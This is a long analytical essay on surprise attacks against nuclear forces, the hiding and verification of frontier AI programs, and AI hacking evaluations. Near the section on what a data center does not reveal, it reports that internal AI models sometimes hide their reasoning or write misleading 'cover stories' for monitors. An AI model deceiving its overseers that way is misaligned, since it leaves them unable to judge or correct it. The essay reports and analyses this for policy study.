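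Estimates of the losses differ widely, partly because some include damaged aircraft as well as destroyed ones. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, concludes that it probably destroyed 12: seven Tu-95MS heavy bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and a cargo plane. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reports that satellite images confirm 15 destroyed aircraft and that drone footage shows up to 23. Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* cites a Janes count of at least 22 destroyed or heavily damaged.

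Even by the lowest count of losses, the damage was remarkably large for what the drones cost. Reported prices range from $500 to $2,000 per drone, so all 117 cost between about $60,000 and $230,000, not counting the trucks, the agents and the long preparation. Russia builds one strategic bomber a year and would need at least seven years to replace its losses, according to *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* (Starchak, 2025).

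Accounts also conflict on the role of AI. CSIS reports that the drones found and struck targets independently, using AI trained to recognize Russian aircraft, while The Cipher Brief reports that the operation relied heavily on human direction. Other accounts suggest that pilots flew the drones remotely and AI took over when the signal was slow or lost. If so, the attack depended much more on hiding the drones than on their autonomy.

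Russia's published nuclear doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons if an attack on critical military sites would disrupt its nuclear response. CSIS judges that Spiderweb met this condition, but found no public sign that Russia had changed its nuclear posture. Vladimir Putin told Donald Trump that Russia would respond, and Russia kept bombing Ukraine with conventional weapons. On June 11 Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, played down the damage, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's nuclear deterrent against US not 'significantly' affected by Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb*.

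Russia could show restraint because most of its nuclear weapons were not on bombers. CSIS estimates that air-launched weapons made up 586 of Russia's 2,832 strategic warheads. Losing every bomber would still have left 2,246 on submarines and land-based missiles. Starchak adds that Russia had been using the bombers to launch conventional cruise missiles at Ukraine, which made them ordinary military targets in practice. The operation was part of a war already under way, and Ukraine could not destroy the rest of the arsenal.

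*The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, in Foreign Affairs, draws the less comfortable lesson that Russia's nuclear threats did not stop Ukraine from attacking nuclear-capable forces. The two readings are compatible, because Russia's secure missiles deterred an attack on its survival but could not protect every bomber. A state whose only deterrent was a few dozen parked aircraft would have faced a much harder decision on June 1, because it could not have known whether a second wave was coming.

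### Israel's drones inside Iran

Twelve days later, Israel used hidden drones to open a much larger attack. Its intelligence agency, Mossad, had reportedly spent months smuggling parts for hundreds of small drones into Iran in suitcases, trucks and shipping containers (FDD, *Israel's Mossad Smuggled Drone Parts Ahead of 'Operation Rising Lion'*, 2025). CSIS's *Ungentlemanly Robots* describes how the drones hit radars and communications, and how over 200 fighter aircraft followed within minutes. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026) reports that the attack killed Iran's three most senior military officers.

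Unlike Ukraine, Israel was trying to prevent retaliation. Ynetnews' *In suitcases and trucks*, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, says that the teams inside Iran destroyed dozens of missiles meant for the first hours of the war and attacked dozens of the trucks that carried them. Iran had said on June 11 that it was ready to answer any attack immediately with hundreds of ballistic missiles. Its first response, about six hours after the attack began, was just over 100 drones. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) thinks that Israel's covert drones had disabled many of the launchers.

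The drones were probably not the only reason Iran was slow to retaliate, since it had also lost the commanders who would have organized a response. It was firing ballistic missiles at Israel within a day. Still, this is the clearest recent example of cheap hidden weapons creating a first-strike advantage. The drones suppressed Iran's retaliation for a few hours, and far more expensive aircraft used that time to attack. Iran had no nuclear weapons to deter the attack.

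CSIS argues that such operations can shrink the time for managing a crisis from hours or days to minutes. This is true of the attack itself, but the smuggling took months, during which police and counterintelligence officers could have discovered it. Discovery can also be dangerous. Gubrud warned that if a state found tiny sabotage devices on its territory, they might be its last warning before an enemy disarmed it. A government that found a truck full of drones beside a missile base during a nuclear crisis would have to guess how many other trucks there were.

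### The hunt for mobile missiles

Iran's missile launchers were supposed to survive by moving. In the wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, attackers had little success hunting such vehicles. Missile Matters' *Race to the Bottom* describes Israel's 2025 campaign as arguably the first to destroy large numbers of mobile launchers from the air. Israeli armed drones stayed over the relevant parts of Iran throughout the war and sometimes hit launchers shortly before they could fire. According to an earlier Foreign Policy Research Institute analysis (2025), Iran kept many launchers in underground bases but lacked the air defenses to protect them as they came out, so Israel could hit the vehicles and the tunnel entrances, trapping the remaining missiles inside.

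CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* considers Israel's campaign against Iran a better guide to an attack on nuclear forces than the 1991 hunt, because Israel had much more at stake and had spent years penetrating the Iranian military. The comparison is worrying for China, which relies partly on mobile missiles. But an attacker would have to defeat China's air defenses before it could keep slow armed drones overhead.

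The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, showed how incomplete such a success can be. In mid-March, Israeli officials said they had destroyed about two-thirds of Iran's launchers, but The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026) reports that this figure had hardly changed after a week of intensive bombing. On April 8, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth called the missile program "functionally destroyed", according to Joint Base San Antonio, a US military base. Two days later, FDD's Long War Journal (2026) cited estimates that 20 to 50 percent of the launchers might remain.

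By early May the American estimate was higher still. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) reports classified assessments that Iran still had about 70 percent of both its mobile launchers and its prewar missiles, and had regained access to about 90 percent of its underground missile facilities. The United States was short of bombs that could destroy deep bunkers, so it tried to seal many entrances instead. The estimates may differ partly because some observers counted buried launchers as lost and Iran later dug them out.

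Trapping missiles underground can protect an attacker's cities and bases for days, which is useful in a conventional war but a poor basis for a nuclear first strike. If Iran had owned 30 nuclear missiles and lost two-thirds of them, ten would have remained. The war also showed that killing commanders does not reliably stop retaliation. Iran had apparently prepared local commanders to act without orders, according to an analyst quoted in the Financial Times' *Military briefing* (2026). The same arrangement in a nuclear force would make retaliation more certain but also increase the risk of a launch the government did not want.

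### Following missiles and submarines with AI

AI could make this kind of hunting possible over much larger areas. Chyba considered a network of satellites that would photograph an enemy's roads almost continuously, with AI searching the images for missile launchers. In 2020, one company's satellites already photographed all the world's land every day, and another company planned to take hourly images with radar, which can see through clouds. Neither system was designed to follow missiles. Chyba thought such a network might become credible within twenty years, first against North Korea.

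Hourly images are still far too infrequent to track a moving launcher. A launcher traveling at 50 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within 50 kilometers of its last known position when the next image arrives, an area of nearly 8,000 square kilometers. With an image every minute, the area shrinks to about two square kilometers. Roads and terrain narrow the search in both cases, but tunnels and decoys make it harder. An attacker would also have to follow every launcher at once, not just find some of them over several weeks.

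This is Beirut's *Has Iran Been Militarily Exposed?* reports that some security experts think AI-assisted analysis, along with better satellites and airborne sensors, has greatly shortened the time between finding a launcher and striking it. This is plausible, but we cannot tell from the campaigns against Iran how much AI contributed, because Israel also had air supremacy and excellent spies.

Submarines are harder to find, because seawater blocks the light and radio waves that satellites use. *Swords and Shields* considers a proposal to search the ocean with a network of sensors and uncrewed vehicles. Covering a patrol area of a million square kilometers would take at least 3,200 sensors if each could detect a submarine 10 kilometers away, and about 80,000 if the range were only 2 kilometers. AI could increase the range by picking out faint signals and could help manage the network, but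 the sensors would still need power and communications, and the submarine's owner could search for the sensors. After locating the submarines, the attacker would still have to reach all of them before any could fire.

An imperfect tracking system can still be destabilizing if the countries it targets believe it works. Chyba expects that Russia or China might respond by preparing to launch missiles on warning of an attack. They might also jam or disable the satellites during a conventional war, which the United States could mistake for preparation for a nuclear strike.

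### Warning and decisions at machine speed

In 2019, the political scientist Michael Horowitz gave an early account of these problems, focusing on how autonomous weapons can operate faster than people and give people less control over choices in battle. Chyba worried that AI-enabled forces would require each side to decide at "machine speed" to keep up. People might formally remain in charge but feel they had to accept the computer's recommendation.

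Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that new Russian weapons might leave the United States so little time that it would need an AI system to detect an attack and direct a response decided in advance. A warhead fired from a submarine 4,000 kilometers away can already arrive in about 14 minutes. Chyba objects that such a system would make serious accidents likely, because its parts would interact in unexpected ways and events would move too fast for people to intervene. A country whose retaliatory force could survive a first strike would not need to respond so quickly.

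AI could also give leaders more time by checking several sensors quickly and rejecting false alarms. Suppose a system always detects a real attack but also raises a false alarm once every 1,000 days. If the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, an alarm is only about 1 percent likely to be real. Making false alarms ten times rarer raises this to about 9 percent, so leaders should still wait for confirmation. But if a severe crisis raises the daily chance of attack to 1 in 100, an alarm from the original system is about 91 percent likely to be real. Better warning therefore reduces false alarms, but leaders are most likely to believe one during a severe crisis, when a mistake is most dangerous.

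Attacks on warning systems are dangerous for the same reason. In May 2024 Ukraine launched drones at Russian radars that detect nuclear missiles, and Ryabkov warned that Russia's response might be "asymmetrical". Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, told Meduza (2025) that the United States had probably hinted to Ukraine to be careful with certain targets. Governments can also agree to limit their own systems. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, although neither side can easily inspect the other's software.

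### Making surprise less rewarding

Many of the weaknesses Ukraine exploited had known fixes. Starchak reports that Russian officials had talked about building aircraft shelters since 2022 but had built none, partly because they assumed nobody would dare to attack nuclear bombers. Each Ukrainian drone carried only about three kilograms of explosive, so solid shelters would probably have prevented much of the damage.

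Russia moved dozens of bombers to more remote bases after Ukraine's attack, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia reportedly redeploys bombers to Far East bases after Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb*. Dispersal forces an attacker to prepare operations in more places, and the discovery of one could expose the others. But only about a quarter of Russia's roughly 100 military airfields have runways long enough for the bombers, and Starchak counts just four that can house them permanently.

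Defenses near the bases could also improve. In an August 2025 test, an American microwave weapon disabled 49 small drones at once by overwhelming their electronics. According to the defense analyst Stacie Pettyjohn, quoted in The Cipher Brief, such weapons have a very short range and need a lot of energy, so they work best as the last layer of a defense.

Decoys are cheaper. If 20 bombers are parked among 60 convincing decoys, an attacker who can't tell them apart and can destroy only 20 targets will hit five real bombers on average. In 2025, Israel wasted some strikes on Iranian F-14 fighters that were either dummies or unable to fly. AI may learn to recognize crude decoys, which would force defenders to make better ones. Decoys also make it harder to count real weapons under an arms-control treaty.

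Limits on satellites would be easier to check, because other countries can observe how many there are and where they orbit. Chyba suggests that states could choose not to build networks large enough to threaten mobile missiles. The United States would then have to give up a possible way to destroy enemy missiles before launch, and its leaders would have to persuade Congress that the country was safer without it.

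## How much of a frontier AI program can be hidden

How easily a frontier AI program can be hidden depends on which part of it a rival wants to see. The satellites that search roads for missile launchers can also photograph data centers, the large buildings full of computer chips where companies train and run AI models. Unlike a mobile launcher, a data center stays in one place, and a big one needs as much electricity as a small city. But a rival that finds the building still doesn't know what the chips are computing, how capable the resulting model is, or who has a copy.

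### Power and buildings

Analysts often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, after a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. An H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts, or roughly 1.4 with its share of the servers and network switches around it. A cluster of 100,000 would therefore draw about 140 megawatts, as much as 115,000 average American homes. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates about 150 megawatts for a cluster that size and suggests that one with newer, denser chips might need 200. A million H100s would draw about 1.4 gigawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces.

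A site's power use shows roughly how big it is, but not exactly how much computing it can do, because newer chips draw more power but also do more work per watt. Suppose a new chip draws 2 kilowatts with its supporting equipment and does the work of two H100s. A 140-megawatt site could then hold 70,000 new chips, equal to 140,000 H100s, but an observer who assumed it held H100s would count only 100,000.

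A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and its cooling equipment makes it detectable. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how this changes with size. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square meters. A site with 1,000 can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, software that searches satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, but the difference in cooling equipment makes the result believable.

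These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that deliberate concealment could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips each. Twenty such clusters would hold 100,000 chips in total, and each would draw only 7 megawatts.

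A state might also put the chips underground, inside a factory or under the sea. Teague and colleagues find that power and cooling would be manageable on the seabed but maintenance would be very hard. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour, and many repairs involve a technician unplugging or cleaning something by hand. Satellites would probably not detect heat from the running chips except in shallow, calm water. Construction would be much easier to notice, because only perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cables, and they broadcast their positions by transponder. Teague and colleagues think a state is more likely to cheat with an underground or disguised site on land.

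### Chips and staff

Chips are easier to count as they leave the factory than to find later. Counting is easier because TSMC has a near-monopoly on making advanced chips, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. This is a generous upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, since those chips probably belong to many owners. Epoch AI knows less about where the chips are and has matched only 15 percent of them to particular buildings, although it looked only for large ones.

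Smuggling can quickly make a count of a country's chips inaccurate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of the country's computing capacity. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates illicit trade, documented purchases of 56 restricted chips by Chinese universities and research institutions for $1.7 million, along with 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. At roughly $30,000 a chip, these together come to about 500 chips, less than a thousandth of the median estimate. C4ADS was mapping smuggling routes, not measuring the total, but the difference shows how little of the trade appears in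 records that outsiders can check. Smuggling would be harder under a treaty that tracked each chip from the factory.

A secret program also needs people, and they may talk. If 500 people know about a program and each has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 39 percent. The Soviet biological weapons program stayed secret for a long time despite its huge staff, which suggests that each person's chance of exposing a program can be far lower in a closed state.

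Rivals can also watch for scientists who stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that research on nuclear fission had disappeared from American and British journals, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. This clue would be weaker today, because leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons. A new algorithm may fit on a few pages and be known to only a handful of employees.

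### How long a covert program could last

The most detailed recent estimates of a covert program come from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. In July 2026 it published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China audit each other's AI chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group thinks the two countries could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, mostly because the largest data centers are too big to hide and sellers' records show where many of the other chips went. The group estimates that if China hid the remaining 1.5 percent, it would need more than a decade to develop an AI system that gave it a decisive advantage.

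Readers discussing AI Futures Project's *Plan A* quote a more careful version of the first estimate, in which China could probably get between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone finds them later. At 1.4 kilowatts each, these would draw 2.1 gigawatts and, at 5,000 chips per site, fill 300 secret sites. More efficient chips would need less power, but there would still be an enormous amount to hide.

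The claim that China would need more than a decade depends on how much a shortage of chips slows research. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing capacity makes rapid, AI-driven progress six times slower, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8. If the same rule holds for a second tenfold cut, a covert project with one percent of an open project's capacity would be 36 times slower, and would need 12 years to make the progress the open project makes in four months. The ends of the group's range give 4 and 21 years.

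These estimates cover how long the project would need, not how long it could escape detection. If the chance of discovery is 10 percent a year, the project has a 66 percent chance of staying hidden for four years but only a 28 percent chance for 12. The AI Futures Project says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

The long delay also assumes that the covert project has to do its own research. If it can steal a finished model, it can skip most of the work. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report based partly on interviews with researchers and former employees. The report found that security at leading AI companies had improved but was still "completely inadequate" against attacks by nation states. The AI Futures Project lists as an open question whether anyone can reliably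 prevent such theft.

### What the building does not reveal

In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026) reported that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The article relies on more than two dozen sources, and some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven for more than 150 years. Unreleased models were also behind the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outsiders learned what these models could do when a company chose to show them or when something went wrong, and could not have learned it from satellite photographs of the data centers.

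Rivals can test a public AI model, but an unreleased one is much harder to judge. In April 2026, when outsiders could not try Anthropic's Mythos model, Georgetown University researcher Andrew Lohn told a US congressional commission that if China wanted to know what the model could do, "they have to steal it" (Lohn 2026, *Andrew Lohn Testimony*). Secrecy therefore gives rivals a reason to spy even if they don't intend to use the model themselves.

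This creates a conflict between safety and stability. Mills reports that people inside both companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, because many employees doubt that the models are safe to release. Doing so would keep dangerous models away from the public, but other countries would lose their simplest way to find out how far behind they are. Governments would have to rely more on spies and guesswork, and could easily overestimate a rival's lead or their own.

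*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that companies could give their own government information about the systems they use internally in exchange for energy and better security. That might help the US government regulate American companies, but it would not reassure China. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* argues that a company could hide even a very rapid burst of AI-driven research, though its author has become somewhat more optimistic about whistleblowers. Mills's article supports that optimism, since more than two dozen people talked, but it is much harder to imagine so many sources inside a military program.

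Developers may not fully understand their own models either. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. An inspector with full access to such a model could test it and still underestimate what it can do.

Copies of a trained model are the easiest part of a program to hide, because running a model takes far less hardware than training one. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion learned numbers. At one byte each, they take up 405 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, so a model that took 16,384 chips to train can run on eight of them, using about 11 kilowatts. Today's frontier models are probably much larger, but they still need far fewer chips to run than to train.

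Concealment does limit how many copies a state can use at once. Suppose one such server can run 50 AI agents. Ten thousand agents would need 1,600 chips and about 2.2 megawatts, which would be easy to conceal because it is well below the size that satellite images reliably reveal. A million agents would need 160,000 chips and 224 megawatts. A workforce of millions would therefore be about as conspicuous as the cluster that trained the model.

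Public procurement documents reveal some military use of AI. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that China's armed forces published over three years. They show the military buying advanced American chips, as well as models trained on American chips or distilled from American models (trained on those models' answers). Such documents can show that a military wants a capability and is paying for it. They are less useful for judging how well it works, and the most sensitive projects are unlikely to appear in public tenders.

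### Uranium and the nanofactory

Treder's contrast between conspicuous nuclear programs and hidden nanotechnology ones holds for the uranium enrichment plants that the superpowers built early in the Cold War. Those plants pumped uranium gas through porous barriers, which took vast amounts of electricity. Modern centrifuges use far less. A centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year might need a few hundred kilowatts at most, compared with 140 megawatts for a large AI cluster. Iran built its Fordow plant inside a mountain, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges, but Western governments still exposed it in 2009, before it had enriched any uranium.

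Inspectors can account for uranium by measuring what enters and leaves a plant. If someone steals a kilogram, the plant has a kilogram less. Chips can be counted in a similar way, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so nothing would be missing. The design files for Treder's nanofactory could be copied in the same way. However, a nanofactory could use its files to build more nanofactories, while a stolen model can't make the chips it needs to run.

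| Part of the program | What a rival can observe | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Production and many sales, but often not the final location | Uranium, which inspectors can count but smugglers can move |
| Large data center | Construction, power lines and cooling equipment | An early Cold War enrichment plant |
| Small cluster | Little that distinguishes it from an ordinary building | A centrifuge plant |
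| Staff | Hiring, publications and defectors | Any secret weapons program |
| Algorithms | Little, unless someone publishes or leaks them | A nanofactory's design files |
| Training run | Heavy power use, but not its purpose | Enrichment, which can serve reactors or bombs |
| Capability | Test results, if the developer releases the model | Neither: inspectors can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, but a model may mislead its testers |
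| Model weights and copies | Almost nothing | A nanofactory's design files, but useless without chips |
| Military use | Some purchases, and effects in combat | A nanofactory, which could make civilian goods or weapons |

The comparison with Treder's factory therefore applies only to the software. A state can hide its software and know-how and copy them with almost no effort, but it can't secretly multiply the computers it needs to run the software, at least while a few companies supply the whole world with advanced chips.

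### What inspectors could check

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists claims that states might want to verify, including how much computing power a training run used, which safety tests a developer ran and how people use the finished model. Most detailed proposals focus on hardware, for the reasons above.

One of the strictest proposals for verification is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its members would declare their clusters of AI chips and accept continuous monitoring on site. If inspectors couldn't be confident that the chips were not training a prohibited model, the operator would have to switch them off. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of evidence, so that a state would have to get past several at once to hide a violation. For example, a company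 that said it had used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations would attract suspicion even if its paperwork was in order.

| Method | What it could catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | New chips that go missing | Chips that disappeared before tracking began |
| Inspectors and cameras at declared sites | Tampering, removal of chips and hidden rooms | Sites that nobody has declared |
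| Satellite images and electricity records | Large undeclared sites | Small or disguised sites, and sites with their own generators |
| Network monitoring and checks on declared work | A prohibited training run disguised as something else | Chips that are not connected to the monitored network |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and their purpose | Fear of punishment, and doubt about whether a witness is telling the truth |

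Electricity records are of limited use for finding hidden AI data centers, because many other businesses also use a lot of power around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough that inspectors could plausibly visit them. Inspectors would also have to sort through cryptocurrency mines, and the American government has identified 137 of those in the United States alone. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary commercial buildings use that much power.

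Checks on declared work are designed to limit how much inspectors learn, a concern that has blocked many other arms-control agreements. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, proposes devices that record the traffic between chips. The data center would keep the records and give the inspectors only a signed code calculated from each one. If anyone later altered a record, it would no longer match its code. The inspectors could choose records at random, and the data center would have to submit them to a secure system for checking.

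Random checks work well against large violations. If one percent of the records come from prohibited work, an inspector who checks 300 has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one record in 100,000 does, the chance falls to 0.3 percent. A frontier training run keeps many thousands of chips busy for weeks, so it should be easy to catch at a monitored site. A short experiment or a single hidden agent would probably go undetected.

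The monitoring equipment may be cheap by industry standards. In their summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars and say it might add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. But much of the equipment doesn't exist yet. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that the plan's own assessment lists core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Friedman also objects to calling the arrangement "trustless", because each side would still have to trust the other's first declaration, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors. That is a fair objection to the word, but arms-control treaties can work without perfect trust as long as cheating is risky enough that a state would rather comply.

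IFP, an American think tank, recommends that government and industry build one fully verifiable data center as a demonstration, and that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing capacity without the other side's cooperation. Such monitoring may prove more important than the demonstration if no treaty comes soon. Satellites disproved the supposed missile gap without any agreement, and they can already show roughly how fast the largest AI clusters are growing. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that public lists of data centers vary in accuracy and completeness, and that images can check them independently.

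### When less computing is enough

All these methods become weaker as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer chips. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100-equivalents to train today, and the number needed halves every year. That number would fall to 10,000, around the limit of reliable satellite detection, in a little over three years, to 1,000 in less than seven, and to 100 in ten. If it halved every eight months, these periods would be a third shorter.

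The limits that states choose can make concealment a problem sooner. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which would ban training runs above a certain number of calculations. The ceilings range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. An H100 chip can realistically perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, so 1,000 of them could reach the lowest ceiling in 29 days. Reaching the highest would take 100,000 of them more than nine months. A low ceiling covers more of the dangerous models, but a state could exceed it in an unremarkable building. Raising the ceiling makes the treaty easier to enforce but may permit the models it was supposed to prevent.

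Developers are also learning to spread a training run over several sites. In *Import AI 398*, Clark (2025) describes a Google DeepMind method that cuts the bandwidth needed between distant sites about a hundredfold, and notes that much AI policy assumes regulators can watch a few large data centers. Spreading the work makes each site harder to recognize, but gives investigators more sites to find and more people to question. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers whistleblowers and other human sources the best remaining defense against very scattered networks, because running one would take many accomplices.

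Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail long before the other controls do. Inspectors can keep monitoring declared chips no matter how few a dangerous model requires, and a secret factory for advanced chips would still be larger and easier to spot than a secret cluster. This is a strong argument for tracking chips early, because every year without tracking adds to the stock that inspectors might never find.

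Even with perfect tracking, a country could break an agreement without building anything in secret. Under Plan A, the two countries would keep adding computing capacity and publishing new algorithms while agreeing not to use the most dangerous ones. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that a government that broke the agreement could apply the banned algorithms almost instantly to chips it already had, and might develop superintelligence within a week. The one-week figure is speculative, because nobody knows how far better software alone could take a model. Inspectors might detect the breach within hours, but other governments could still have only days to respond. The AI Futures Project acknowledges the criticism and suggests studying a version that would mainly limit the number of chips instead. A cheater would then have fewer chips to use, and inspectors would find the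 limit easier to enforce.

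## AI cyber capabilities as a test case

Cyberattack is one military use of AI that a state can expand on chips it already owns, without building anything satellites could photograph. It is also the existing AI capability closest to what the nanotechnology writers described. Like other software, the tools are cheap to copy and easy to hide. But they give access to other people's computers, while a nanofactory would produce physical weapons. Scholars disagree about how useful that access is in a war.

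### Flaws that only the attacker knows

Attackers and defenders both search software for flaws. A flaw is a "zero day" if the software's makers and users don't yet know about it. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, exploited four zero days in Windows.

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply their idea of offensive-then-defensive scaling to this search. A system contains N flaws, the attacker devotes A units of effort to finding them, and the defender devotes D. Each unit finds one flaw on average until none are left. The number of zero days the attacker can expect to hold is

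min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the chance that the defender has missed each one. If a system has 10 flaws and each side finds 5, the defender misses half of the attacker's 5 on average, which leaves the attacker with an average of 2.5 zero days.

The table applies the formula to a system with 10 flaws. The third column keeps the defender's effort fixed and gives the least effort the attacker would need to be left with one zero day. The last column drops the assumption that defenders repair every flaw they find.

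| Effort on each side | Zero days the attacker holds | Attacker's effort needed to hold one | Usable flaws if defenders repair only 60% of their finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 0 | No effort is enough | 4.0 |

When both sides search a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more zero days. Beyond 5 units of searching, the defender finds so many flaws that the attacker has fewer and fewer zero days.

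Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides use similar AI models, they may find many of the same flaws, which would help the defender. If an attacker found 5 flaws and the defender found 80 percent of them, the attacker would have one zero day left instead of 2.5. Before AI, the overlap seems to have been small. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated that outsiders publicly disclosed about 5.7 percent of a stockpile of zero days in a year.

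New code makes defense harder because it adds new flaws. Suppose programmers add 4 flaws a month and the defender finds and repairs half of those present. The number of flaws at the start of each month settles at 8, because each month the defender removes 4 and new code adds 4. A defender who finds and repairs 90 percent still starts each month with about 4.4 flaws, nearly all of them new. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect AI to favor defense decisively only if it lets defenders find most of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

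Slow repair could matter even more. In the last column of the table, the attacker's position improves until effort reaches about 8 units and then hardly worsens. In that case, better search tools on both sides would mostly help attackers, because defenders would know about many flaws they had not fixed. Defense's long-run advantage in the original model thus depends on how quickly organizations install repairs.

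### A hardened network for $168

On December 1, 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of its hardest test of AI hacking so far. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no planted way in, so the models had to find a route that the designers did not know existed. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts without human help. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 attempts that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

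*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168 in model usage and took 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra needed $429 and 42.6 hours. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row are fairly strong evidence of reliability, because a model with a true success rate below about 78 percent would manage that less than one time in 20.

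These results come from unusual conditions, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes in detail. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it or responding. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search.

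The test shows that AI can cheaply get through a well-designed network that nobody is guarding, but not whether it could avoid detection or do lasting damage on a live network. AISI calls the result a floor because the models may be capable of more than this network required.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation, found more failures. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones in a set based on real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14 and 17 percent at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level. Progress was fast on both tests, but success on one simulated network poorly predicts success against the most difficult targets.

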